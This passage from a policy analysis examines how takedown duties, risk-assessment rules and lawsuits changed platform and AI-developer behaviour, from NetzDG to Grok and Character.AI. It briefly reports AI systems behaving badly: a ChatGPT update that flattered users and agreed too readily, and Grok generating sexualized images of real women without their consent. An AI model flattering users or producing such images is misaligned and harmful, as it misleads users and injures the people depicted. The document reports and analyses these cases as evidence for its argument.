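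The researchers could download only tweets that were still online, so their estimates combine the effect of Twitter deleting hateful posts with the effect of prevention, which is users writing fewer of them. The data can't separate the two, although the monthly number of tweets about refugees didn't visibly fall.

Jiménez Durán and colleagues also studied 10,080 attacks and other incidents directed at refugees. After the law took effect, these fell more in places where the AfD had more Facebook followers, with an additional 1% drop for each standard deviation in followers (a measure of how much places typically differ). A separate comparison with a weighted average of 21 other countries suggests that Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds each year. The effect was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals. Surveys found no improvement in attitudes toward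 refugees. The researchers think the law made attacks harder to organize.

The data are unusually good for this kind of question, but hate crime was already falling from its 2016 peak. Before the law, hate crime had followed similar trends in places with many AfD followers and places with few, which makes it less likely that the decline was just the refugee crisis fading. That explanation is still possible, because Germany passed only one such law on one date.

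The companies' own reports are cruder evidence of how platforms handled complaints. In the first half of 2018, YouTube received about 215,000 complaints and removed 27% of the reported items, while Twitter received about 265,000 and removed 11%. Both left up most of what was reported, whereas defenders of immunity predict that a platform will delete whatever somebody reports. Facebook handled reports about only 1,704 posts, partly because its form was hard to find, and in 2019 the German authorities fined it €2 million for underreporting complaints.

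NetzDG is good evidence that a takedown rule with serious penalties leads to more removal, and some evidence that such a rule can reduce harm beyond the posts people report. It provides little evidence about detection, because a network could comply by dealing with its complaints, without searching for anything itself.

### FOSTA and the sites that left

The US Congress took a harsher approach to sex trafficking in 2018 with FOSTA, which removed part of section 230's immunity and made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is 25 years if the site promotes the prostitution of five or more people or its operator recklessly disregards that running it contributes to sex trafficking. Victims of either aggravated offense can sue.

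GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), an audit by Congress's watchdog, explains why comparing the market before and after FOSTA cannot measure the law's effect. Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex advertisements, on April 6, 2018, five days before FOSTA became law. In the following months, many other sites closed or moved their servers abroad, mainly to Europe. Buyers and sellers scattered across advertising sites, review boards, "sugar dating" services and social media.

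Craigslist is clearer evidence because of its timing. It closed its entire personals section in March 2018, within days of the Senate's vote and about two weeks before the Backpage seizure. Most of the ads had nothing to do with trafficking. In the terms of Grimmelmann and Zhang's model, Craigslist earned little from each ad and couldn't easily tell which were dangerous, so it removed the whole category without reviewing the ads.

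Detection may have become worse. The head of a software company that tracks the market told GAO that the sites that replaced Backpage might be unable to attract or afford the technical staff needed to screen ads. The FBI reported in a 2019 document that its ability to identify victims and traffickers had fallen significantly after Backpage was seized. Backpage had generally answered legal requests for information, while getting evidence from a foreign site can take months or years. These effects come mostly from the seizure, but FOSTA gave the surviving sites another reason to stay out of reach of US authorities.

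The new legal powers went almost unused. By March 2021, prosecutors had brought one case for an aggravated violation, and a court had dismissed the only civil claim. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that older charges such as money laundering worked well. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit held in *Does v. Reddit* that a website keeps its immunity from trafficking victims' lawsuits unless its own conduct amounts to criminal trafficking, so a large site that is merely careless is unlikely to be held liable.

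Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform* calls FOSTA a cautionary tale and points to research suggesting that the law put sex workers in more danger, because some lost the websites they had used and had to work on the street. FOSTA bases liability on intent and recklessness, and a firm can avoid both by leaving the market. The law doesn't specify what precautions would be enough for a firm that wants to stay.

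### Filters under Article 17

The European Union's 2019 change to its copyright rule should have produced more detection. Article 17 of the Copyright Directive, which goes well beyond section 512, applies to commercial services that store and promote large amounts of material their users upload. Such a service is liable for unlicensed works unless it promptly removes reported items and has made its "best efforts" to obtain a license, block works that copyright owners have identified in advance, and keep reported works from reappearing.

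The directive avoids the word "filter" and forbids a general duty to monitor. Poland challenged it on free-speech grounds, but the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2022. The court accepted that services with huge volumes of uploads can comply in practice only by using automatic recognition tools. But it also held that services can't use filters that fail to distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, and needn't block material if they would have to assess its legality themselves. Germany's implementing law generally protects clips of up to 15 seconds from automatic blocking if the uploader has combined them with other material and used less than half of the work.

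Member states had until June 2021 to pass their own versions, and some were years late. Germany's took effect that August, while Poland's didn't come until 2024. A researcher could in principle use the delay to compare uploads in the two countries, but the biggest services were already filtering. YouTube had been doing so for almost 14 years by the deadline. The rise in its copyright actions since 2022 is hard to interpret because the totals are global and YouTube also had more videos and more registered works to match.

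Article 17 probably mattered more for middle-sized services. A service less than three years old with annual turnover below €10 million doesn't have to block works in advance, and it must keep reported works from reappearing only if it has more than five million monthly visitors. Once it turns three or grows past the turnover limit, it faces the full duty. One company told Urban and colleagues that it paid $25,000 a month for commercial filtering. That would be a little under 3% of turnover for a service with €10 million a year, which a profitable firm could afford but one that barely breaks even would struggle to pay.

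The directive clearly turned an optional filter into something close to a legal requirement. It is much harder to say whether this reduced infringement. The directive also gave copyright owners more bargaining power over licenses, which was one of its main purposes and has nothing to do with safety.

### Risk reports under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a general duty of prevention. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They must do so every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. The European Commission can fine a company that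 breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The duty has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023, but the first fine for poor risk assessment came almost three years later, in May 2026, when the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million (European Commission, *Commission fines Temu € 200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges and access to data. Slaughter and May's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under the DSA* explains that Temu had relied on generic information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. The Commission had more specific evidence, some of it from testers who shopped on Temu as ordinary customers (European Commission, 2026).

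Two months later, AliExpress received the largest fine so far. *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that the company had not done enough about counterfeits, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics. AliExpress called the fine disproportionate and pointed to its investment in risk assessment and product safety.

These cases show that companies broke the rules, but not yet that the rules made anyone safer. The Commission opened its case against Temu in October 2024. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that two years later the Commission accepted a plan under which Temu will analyze the risks on its platform, measure whether its safeguards work and examine whether its recommendations promote illegal goods. The plan is mostly meant to find out what is wrong, and the Commission has also made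 a preliminary finding that Temu's existing safeguards are too weak.

The case against Meta is more worrying. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes scam advertisements that users in the EU saw billions of times, some of which used AI-generated versions of public figures to promote investments. Meta had identified the risk, but it "remained largely unchanged" over four annual reports. The Commission thinks Meta should verify its advertisers, detect scams proactively and make them easier to report. Meta can still contest the finding, but if it holds up, the company met its duty to report the risk for years without doing enough to reduce it.

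Financial incentives may explain this. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam ads, while the riskiest of those ads earned it about $3.5 billion every six months. Meta said the documents gave a selective picture. If a quarter of that revenue came from the EU, the EU share would be about $1.75 billion a year, and a fine the size of AliExpress's would equal about four months of it. The maximum fine, 6% of Meta's 2024 revenue, would be nearly $10 billion, or more than five years' worth. A duty to prevent harm can therefore give Meta a strong incentive, but only if the company expects a fine much closer to the maximum than the Commission has imposed so far.

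The Act has worked faster against a new product. In April 2024, TikTok released an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain that rewarded users with points for watching videos. The Commission objected that TikTok hadn't first assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August promised never to bring them back in the EU. The Act therefore changed the product's design before the feature had reached most of Europe. TikTok lost little, though, since it gave up an experiment and kept its main business.

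Changing an established product is harder. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission has now made another preliminary finding, this time about TikTok's main feed, which is the core of its business.

The new duties have not fixed complaint handling either. *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*, from INACH, cites monitors who sent platforms notices about hate speech. When they reported illegal content as ordinary users, Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess it. TikTok took half an hour but left nearly 80% of the content up. When expert organizations used specialized channels, platforms removed more than 85%. The monitors chose what to report and judged its legality themselves, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but those choices are unlikely to explain the gap between half an hour and 41 days.

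### Age checks and file scans in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, also requires services to assess and reduce risks, but the regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes that describe specific measures. A service that follows the codes counts as complying with the duties they cover. Ofcom can fine one that doesn't up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The rules on illegal content took effect in March 2025. In July 2025, sites that allow pornography had to start using "highly effective" methods to check visitors' ages.

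The July deadline quickly produced visible changes in design. Pornhub introduced age checks, as did Reddit, Bluesky and X for some of their material. According to the analytics firm Similarweb, Pornhub's British traffic fell by 47% in about two weeks. That figure overstates the effect on what people watched, because apps that disguise a user's location rose to the top of the download charts, and British visitors who use them appear to be from another country. The Washington Post also found that traffic had grown at pornography sites that ignored the law. It is unknown how many of the lost visitors were children, the group Parliament wanted to protect.

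Ofcom's work on child sexual abuse images is a smaller but better test of detection. Its codes tell file-sharing services to compare uploads with hashes of known images, which American law leaves voluntary. By October 2025, two such services, 1Fichier and Gofile, had installed the technology after Ofcom intervened. Four others blocked visitors from Britain instead. Ofcom had picked these services because it was worried about them, so they aren't typical, and the ones that withdrew still operate elsewhere. But it is unusual to see a legal duty lead so directly to a firm adopting a detection tool.

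Small communities also had to choose between complying and leaving. A forum for hamster owners closed in March 2025 because of the Act. Ofcom says its demands are proportionate to a service's size and risk, but volunteers still have to read the rules and write a risk assessment, and they see the same maximum penalty as large companies do. Bluesky's behavior suggests that the breadth of a duty matters as well as its cost. The company accepted Britain's age checks, which cover only certain material and features, but in August 2025 it blocked access from Mississippi, whose law required checks on every user.

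### Checking before publication

In December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further than any of these laws in a case about one advertisement (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23*, 2025). In 2018, someone had used a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia to advertise a woman's sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number and without her consent. She complained, and Russmedia removed the ad within an hour, but other websites had already copied it.

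Russmedia had done everything a pure takedown rule would require. The court held that this wasn't enough under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that the hosting exemption was no defense. Before publishing an ad that contains sensitive data, a marketplace must identify it as such and verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is true and no other exception applies, the marketplace must refuse the ad. It must also try to stop other sites from copying the sensitive ads it does publish.

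No data exist yet on how marketplaces have responded, but their incentive is easy to estimate. The first Romanian court to hear the case awarded the woman €7,000, though an appeal court reversed the award. If one ad in 10,000 led to such an award, checking ads would save a site an average of 70 cents per ad. Avoiding damages would therefore justify a quick automated scan, but not a €2 identity check on every advertiser. To justify that check, a site would also have to face the threat of regulatory fines, which can reach 4% of turnover under the GDPR. A site could also scan every ad and verify identities only when the scan found something sensitive.

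Lawyers disagree about the ruling's reach. EU Law Analysis' *Image rights and false claims* (2025) notes that some commentators think it reshapes the duties of online services generally, while others doubt that it extends far beyond cases like this one. In *Toward a two-tier liability regime for online platforms*, the law firm August Debouzy expects the same reasoning to apply under the Digital Services Act, which came later than the facts of the case. If courts applied that reasoning to social networks, it would become very difficult to post anonymously about other people's health, religion or sex lives, whether as abuse or as journalism.

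Under a 2014 Brazilian law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. In June 2025, Brazil's Supreme Court found this rule partly unconstitutional. Baker McKenzie's *Article 19 of the Brazilian Internet Legal Framework is partially unconstitutional* describes a much wider notice-and-takedown rule, plus a duty of care for certain serious content. The court-order rule still generally applies to defamation.

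The duty of care covers material such as child sexual abuse and incitement to suicide. A platform is liable under it only for a "systemic failure" to take adequate measures. Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court modifies the Internet Civil Framework and expands platform liability* explains that one illegal post isn't enough. The court settled the remaining appeals in June 2026. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987* (2026) reports that the court said this isn't strict liability and gave platforms 60 days after publication of the ruling's minutes to set up the necessary systems.

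In the Global Network Initiative's *From Shield to Scrutiny*, critics object that one judge might find a systemic failure in ten posts while another might require hundreds. They also worry that courts will count the posts the safeguards missed instead of judging the safeguards themselves, which would bring the rule closer to strict liability than the court intended. The ruling also applies to blogs and small forums, not just large platforms.

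Brazil may eventually provide better evidence than Europe, though it is too early for results. The same platforms there now face a court-order rule for some content, a takedown rule for other content and a duty of care for the most serious content. Researchers could compare how each category changed after the ruling, but they would have to account for software recognizing a known abuse image far more easily than a libel.

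### Which duties changed what firms did

The table gives a judgment on each law, based on evidence of very uneven quality.

| Change in the law | Removal | Detection | Product design |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG | Probably increased | No clear evidence | Reporting buttons |
| FOSTA | Whole sections and sites closed | May have worsened, mainly after the Backpage seizure | Features withdrawn |
| Article 17 | Effect unclear | Filters became close to mandatory, but the largest services already had them | More pressure to license |
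| Digital Services Act risk duties | No clear effect | Mostly promises so far | TikTok Lite rewards withdrawn; larger changes in dispute |
| Online Safety Act | Effect unclear | Hash matching at some file-sharing services | Age checks within weeks |
| *Russmedia* and Brazil | Too early | Too early | Too early |

As expected, penalties for ignoring complaints mainly increased removal. Detection and design changed fastest where a regulator named a specific measure and could easily check whether a firm had adopted it, as with British age checks. The broad European duty to assess and reduce risks has so far produced change more slowly. Even if firms know best which precautions work, Meta's four reports suggest that they may not act on that knowledge when the harm is profitable and the penalty is distant.

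Specific duties have their own weakness, because a regulator can specify only measures that already exist. Hash matching was 16 years old when Ofcom began to require it. A similar rule for AI could make every developer install a proven classifier, but it couldn't require a technique that nobody has invented.

Ordinary legal claims can change design too. The Brussels Times' *EU says Meta should step up teen protection following historic US fine* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed with American state attorneys general to pay up to $17 billion and to restrict Instagram and Facebook for teenagers. The Commission had demanded changes to the same apps in July, and its spokesman responded to the settlement by asking Meta to offer European children the same protection. This isn't a fair comparison, since the American cases had been running for years and Meta has so far only promised the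 restrictions. But the sum is more than 25 times the largest fine under the Digital Services Act, and no American law had specified in advance which features Meta had to change.

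## What AI developers did under takedown duties and under lawsuits

AI developers have a much shorter record than platforms. The federal takedown duty for intimate images has applied only since May 2026, and the first major lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot was filed in October 2024. But the events are well documented, so we can compare each safety change with what had just happened to the company.

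### What the Take It Down Act requires

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025. One part of the law took effect immediately and makes it a crime in most circumstances to knowingly publish an intimate image of someone without their consent, including a realistic AI-made image. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for the other part, the 48-hour removal duty.

A removal request under the TAKE IT DOWN Act is easier to make than a copyright notice. The form on Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* requires a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief good-faith statement that the person shown didn't consent. The requester doesn't have to swear to anything under penalty of perjury, and the Act gives the uploader no right to a counter-notice. A platform isn't liable for removing a lawful picture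 in good faith, but it risks a penalty of more than $53,000 if it misses the deadline, so its safest policy is to remove almost everything people report.

The duty falls on whoever displays the image. Suppose a man uses an app to make a fake nude from a coworker's photograph, then posts it on a forum. Once she complains, the forum has to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows about. The app doesn't have to block his next request. If the app also displays users' pictures, it may have to delete the one she reported. But a new fake made from the same photograph isn't an identical copy, so she would have to complain again.

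The Act covers only images that show nudity or sexual acts, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini usually falls outside it, however humiliating.

The "nudify" services that the FTC warned in May could meet the takedown duty by adding a working complaint form and acting on requests, while still undressing people in photographs. In September, the agency invited victims to report platforms that miss the deadline (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). These steps may speed up removal, but they give the maker of an image generator little reason to change it.

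### How Grok changed

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX. It is built into Musk's social network X, where it can publicly reply to posts with images it makes. X therefore hosts the images that xAI's tool produces.

xAI's rules already prohibited pornographic images of real people, but its safeguards were weak. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok would put women in bikinis or lingerie when users asked it to "remove her clothes". That August, xAI launched a video tool with a "spicy" setting, and a reporter at The Verge got topless footage of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. The company therefore had public warnings months before the scandal that made Grok notorious.

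In late December 2025, large numbers of X users began asking Grok to undress women in photographs. The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours on January 5 and 6 and estimated that it was producing 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. At that rate, Grok would have produced about 320,000 such images in the 48 hours that the Take It Down Act allows for removing an image.

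Individual complaints did little to stop Grok from making sexualized images. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said that it kept making them of her after she told it to stop. The table shows what happened shortly before each main change in 2026.

| Date | What had just happened | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | A week of bad publicity, a French referral to prosecutors and questions from Britain's Ofcom | Only paying subscribers could get images from Grok's account on X, though other ways to make them stayed free |
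| January 14 | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Ofcom opened an investigation, and California opened another | X announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| January 21–23 | The Philippines and Malaysia were blocking Grok | Both restored access after promises of new safeguards or their introduction |
| By March 19 | Three Tennessee teenagers had sued xAI on March 16 | The separate image tool, Grok Imagine, became available only to paying subscribers |

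The January 14 announcement came hours after California opened its investigation, Channels TV reported. But xAI probably couldn't have designed the block in those few hours, so the investigation may have affected the timing of the announcement more than the decision. The bans in Asia are a more plausible cause because they made xAI lose users immediately. Malaysia and the Philippines also explicitly tied their bans to safeguards by restoring access in return for them.

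Lawsuits and takedown duties do not explain the January changes well. St. Clair sued on January 15, a day after the block, and platforms' duties under the Take It Down Act did not begin for another four months. xAI may have expected lawsuits, however. The March restriction came three days after a lawsuit, but xAI also had an obvious commercial reason to charge for an expensive product.

Some of X's changes achieved less than its announcements suggested. X promised to stop users from generating images of people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images were illegal, according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). Two days after the announcement, California still sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). CBS News found in late January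 that users could still undress people with Grok, and Wired reported in June that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. By then the 48-hour rule was in force, but it requires a platform to act only if someone sends a request.

xAI's response has been to blame its users. Musk warned in January that people who used Grok to make illegal material would face consequences, and the company began suing some of them in July. Police have also arrested several people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse images, in some cases after X reported them, according to Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn. These measures may deter some misuse, but a lawsuit against one user does nothing to make the tool safer.

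British law applied to X more easily than to Grok. Ofcom set out to check, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* reports that Ofcom couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok service because the Online Safety Act didn't cover that kind of generation. A duty to prevent harm in advance doesn't help much if it applies only to the company that displays the images. In October, Ofcom narrowed the X investigation to the company's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. The investigation was still open nine months after it began.

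### Image generators that refused earlier

Other companies had shown years earlier that an image generator could block many of these requests. In 2022, OpenAI removed explicit images from the training data for its DALL·E 2 generator and at first barred users from uploading photographs of realistic faces. It allowed them to edit faces that September, after improving its filters. Google announced its Imagen generator the same year but did not release it publicly at the time, partly because of the risk of misuse.

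Customers don't always welcome these precautions. Stability AI released its Stable Diffusion model in August 2022 with a filter that users could switch off, since they could download the model and run it themselves. For version 2, in November, the company removed most nudity from the training data. Users complained about picture quality, and about two weeks later Stability released a version whose training data was filtered less strictly.

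Companies with safeguards have also had failures. In January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post got more than 47 million views. Some of the images were made with Microsoft's Designer tool, and Microsoft tightened the tool's restrictions after the publicity. In December 2025, Wired reported that people were using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to alter photos of women to show them in bikinis. Grok was unusual mainly because it made such images easy to create and posted them publicly.

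All these companies operated under the same US law, which in 2022 had no takedown duty for intimate images. US courts had also not ordered any AI developer to pay major damages over such images. The law therefore can't explain why OpenAI blocked more than xAI did. OpenAI probably blocked more because it wanted to sell to schools and large businesses, while xAI advertised Grok as less restricted than its rivals. This supports the argument that market incentives can lead to prevention, but only at companies whose customers value it.

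### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has tried to require these safeguards. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a company that controls an app, website or other service must not let users "nudify" a picture, that is, make a realistic image of an intimate part that the original didn't show. The company breaks the law as soon as a user does this, even if no one complains. The person depicted can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each use. Tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill are exempt, which probably excludes ordinary photo-editing software from the law.

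A company that earned five cents per picture and paid the maximum penalty for each violation would lose money if more than one picture in ten million broke the law. This gives the company a strong incentive to prevent harm, but also an incentive to stop serving Minnesota or to refuse every request to edit a photograph of a person.

Minnesota's ban on AI nudification took effect on August 1, 2026. xAI had sued five days earlier, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on September 4, partly because the company had waited nearly three months after the bill was signed to sue. He didn't decide whether xAI was likely to win its constitutional claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2, a federal appeals court paused the law while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals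 Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The ban had been in force for two months, too short a time to learn much about its effects.

xAI claims that it already prohibits nude deepfakes made without consent, and MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) quotes its description of Grok's safeguards as "rigorous protections". It might seem odd for such a company to fight the ban, but under this law good safeguards are no defense when one fails.

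The US Justice Department supports xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudify apps (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Masnick reluctantly supports it too. He considers the apps harmful but the law far too broad. Minnesota's highest court upheld an earlier state law on sharing private sexual images in 2020, partly because it covered only people who shared them intentionally and without consent. The new ban has neither limit, so it would apply even if a woman asked for a fake nude image of herself. The legislature could fix that without weakening the incentive to protect people who haven't consented.

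Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before it can be liable. In 1959, the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles law that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if the booksellers didn't know what the books contained. The justices feared that booksellers would sell only what they had read.

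If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, legislatures may have to base liability for some outputs on what the developer knew. A complaint is one of the easiest ways to prove knowledge, so the First Amendment could push AI law toward notice-and-takedown, regardless of the effect on prevention. Courts might still allow negligence claims for some outputs, since private individuals can win defamation suits without proving that the speaker knew a statement was false.

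### The Senate's deepfake bill

Congress is considering another takedown rule, the NO FAKES Act. It would give every American a federal right to control AI replicas of their voice and likeness, with exceptions for uses such as news reporting and parody. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, 2026 (Law360, *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*). The vote was unanimous, though three Republican senators raised free-speech concerns (Music Business Worldwide, *NO FAKES*). The full Senate and the House would still have to pass it.

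The NO FAKES Act would require online services to remove digital replicas after a notice. The 2026 version would also let the person who posted the material contest its removal, a protection that the Take It Down Act lacks. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes this right to contest removal as the biggest change from earlier drafts.

The bill may do more for prevention than the Take It Down Act, because companies could be liable for producing an unauthorized replica as well as distributing one, according to Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*. The developer of a voice generator that copied a singer could then owe damages for the copy itself, but would probably argue that the user produced it, much as xAI blames the people who typed the requests.

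### Character.AI and OpenAI after the lawsuits

Damages suits over chatbots have mostly concerned suicide and the safety of teenagers. The table lists the main safety changes made by the two companies that have faced the best-known cases, along with what happened just before each change.

| Date | What had just happened | Safety change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death | Character.AI announced changes to its models for minors and a reminder after an hour of use |
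| December 12, 2024 | Two Texas families had sued Character.AI three days earlier | It announced a separate model for teenagers and promised parental controls |
| August 26, 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI that day | OpenAI published plans for parental controls and better crisis responses |
| September 29, 2025 | The FTC had questioned both companies, and parents had testified in the Senate | OpenAI launched parental controls |
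| October 29, 2025 | More families had sued, California had passed a chatbot law, and senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors | Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 |
| January 2026 | Seven more suits against OpenAI in November | OpenAI began estimating users' ages so it could restrict what minors see |

The changes closely resembled what the families said was missing. Garcia complained that Character.AI had given children a product designed for adults, and two months later the company had a separate model for teenagers. OpenAI had parental controls within five weeks of the Raine suit, after offering ChatGPT without them for almost three years.

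Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors was the most drastic change, because it removed a core feature for a whole group of customers. The company's chief executive said minors were less than 10% of its users. The company attributed the decision to news reports, questions from regulators, and its own concerns about how teenagers use chatbots. But the ban came a year after Garcia sued, when the company faced several lawsuits and a court had refused to dismiss hers. Liability probably contributed, although it is impossible to say how much.

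On October 12, 2026, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. Investors once valued it at more than $1 billion, but in early December a buyer won its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's financial problems had possible causes other than lawsuits, including the loss of its founders to Google in 2024, so the bankruptcy isn't evidence that lawsuits destroyed it.

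The bankruptcy does show how a company can become judgment-proof. Filing for bankruptcy generally pauses private lawsuits against a company, and people with unpaid claims must share what remains with other creditors. Insurance or a wealthier defendant may cover some of the loss, and Garcia, for example, had also sued Google. But a startup that expects to run out of money has less reason to worry about damages it might owe in five years.

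### Changes that didn't need a lawsuit

Companies have sometimes acted quickly when no family had sued. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Users complained and posted alarming examples, and within four days OpenAI had begun withdrawing the update. It later acknowledged that some of its testers had thought before the release that the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but that the company had relied on more favorable results from other tests.

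Complaints worked well here because the fault affected many customers, they could easily see it, and OpenAI could restore an older version of the model. Most harms are harder to notice and reverse.

Months before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which eight people died, OpenAI banned the killer's account but did not tell the police. After the attack, Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, and within weeks OpenAI said it would report dangerous users more readily. The family of a wounded girl sued only after that announcement, so political pressure and publicity seem to have been enough to change the policy.

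### An investigation without a victim's lawsuit

The Federal Trade Commission can investigate a company without waiting for an injured person to sue. In September 2025, as part of a study that did not accuse any company of wrongdoing, it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to explain how they measured and limited their chatbots' effects on children.

The newer, more serious investigation began in summer 2026. In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC has not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

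Anthropic has said that the probe could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. This is only a forecast, but it suggests that regulators can affect product design before a court awards damages.

The agency is relying on its general power over unfair and deceptive practices. A company can reduce its risk of a deception charge by making its product as safe as it claims or by claiming less, and claiming less is much cheaper. An investigation into unfair practices gives a company a better reason to improve its safeguards, because the company can't excuse a dangerous product by describing it modestly.

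### What the dates can show

Large AI companies announce safety measures so often that some announcements will follow a lawsuit by chance. If a company made one announcement a month on average, at random times, the chance of at least one in the week after any given lawsuit would be about 20%, and the chance of one on the same day would be about 3%. OpenAI's announcement on the day of the Raine suit was therefore probably not a coincidence.

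But a company can control when it publishes a plan more easily than when it finishes the work. By the time Garcia's suit became public, Character.AI had already added a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline, and it said it had been investing in safety for the previous six months. That investment may have been a response to legal risk, since Garcia's son had died eight months before the suit became public.

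The effect of lawsuits is also hard to separate from the effect of publicity. A death leads to a lawsuit, which leads to news coverage, which attracts legislators and worries customers. The damages may matter less to a rich company than these other consequences. The best evidence that liability had an effect is that the new measures closely match the complaints, but a company responding only to news coverage would probably have chosen similar measures.

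Announcements can also exaggerate progress. In October 2025, seven weeks after Raine's parents sued, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would relax some of the restrictions it had added for mental health reasons. He argued that they had made ChatGPT less useful to adults who didn't need them and that OpenAI now had better tools for those who did. He may be right, but a list of new safeguards doesn't show whether users are safer overall. Neither company publishes enough about its safety spending to show whether it rose after the lawsuits.

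### Safety work that came before the lawsuits

Some of the most expensive safety work began well before these cases. In 2019, OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months because it worried people would use the model to produce disinformation. The company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and improving it before release, with help from over 50 outside experts. Anthropic says it had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing.

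Character.AI also had a filter for sexual content by late 2022 and kept it even though users petitioned to remove it. So the companies that families later sued had worked on safety, but they had concentrated on other dangers, such as pornography and requests for dangerous information, and paid less attention to what might happen when a lonely teenager talked to a chatbot for months. On the day Raine's parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

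This early work is good evidence that some developers will pay for prevention before anyone has sued them. Their founders worried about the technology, and a dangerous chatbot would have been hard to sell to businesses. But the work is weaker evidence of what developers would do under a takedown rule. No AI developer had a safe harbor that excused it from liability for all harm before a complaint, so even in 2019 developers could have faced negligence or product liability claims.

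## What each liability design would pay an AI developer to do

We can calculate which precautions each legal rule would make worth paying for, even though we can't isolate the effect of any one rule from AI developers' record. The firm in the earlier example could spend $20 million a year on a safeguard that would prevent 80 of its 100 yearly incidents, each of which costs a victim $1 million.

### One safeguard under eight rules

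Suppose 30% of victims recover their full losses when the law lets them sue. Under notice-and-staydown, suppose 30 of the 100 incidents repeat something a victim has already reported, and the firm must pay for all 30. The table leaves out legal fees and includes the cost of handling complaints only for notice-and-takedown. Without either safe harbor, the firm would be strictly liable.

| Rule | Yearly cost without the safeguard | Yearly cost with it | When the firm buys it |
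|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket immunity | $0 | $20 million | If each incident loses it more than $250,000 in business |
| Notice-and-takedown | $1.5 million | $20.3 million | If each report costs more than about $830,000 to handle |
| Notice-and-staydown | $30 million | $26 million | If more than 25% of incidents are repeats |
| Strict liability | $30 million | $26 million | If more than 25% of victims recover |
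| Negligence | $30 million | $20 million | If more than 20% of victims recover |
| Ex ante duty | The expected fine | $20 million | If the expected fine is more than $20 million |
| Safe harbor for installing the safeguard | $30 million | $20 million | If more than 20% of victims recover |
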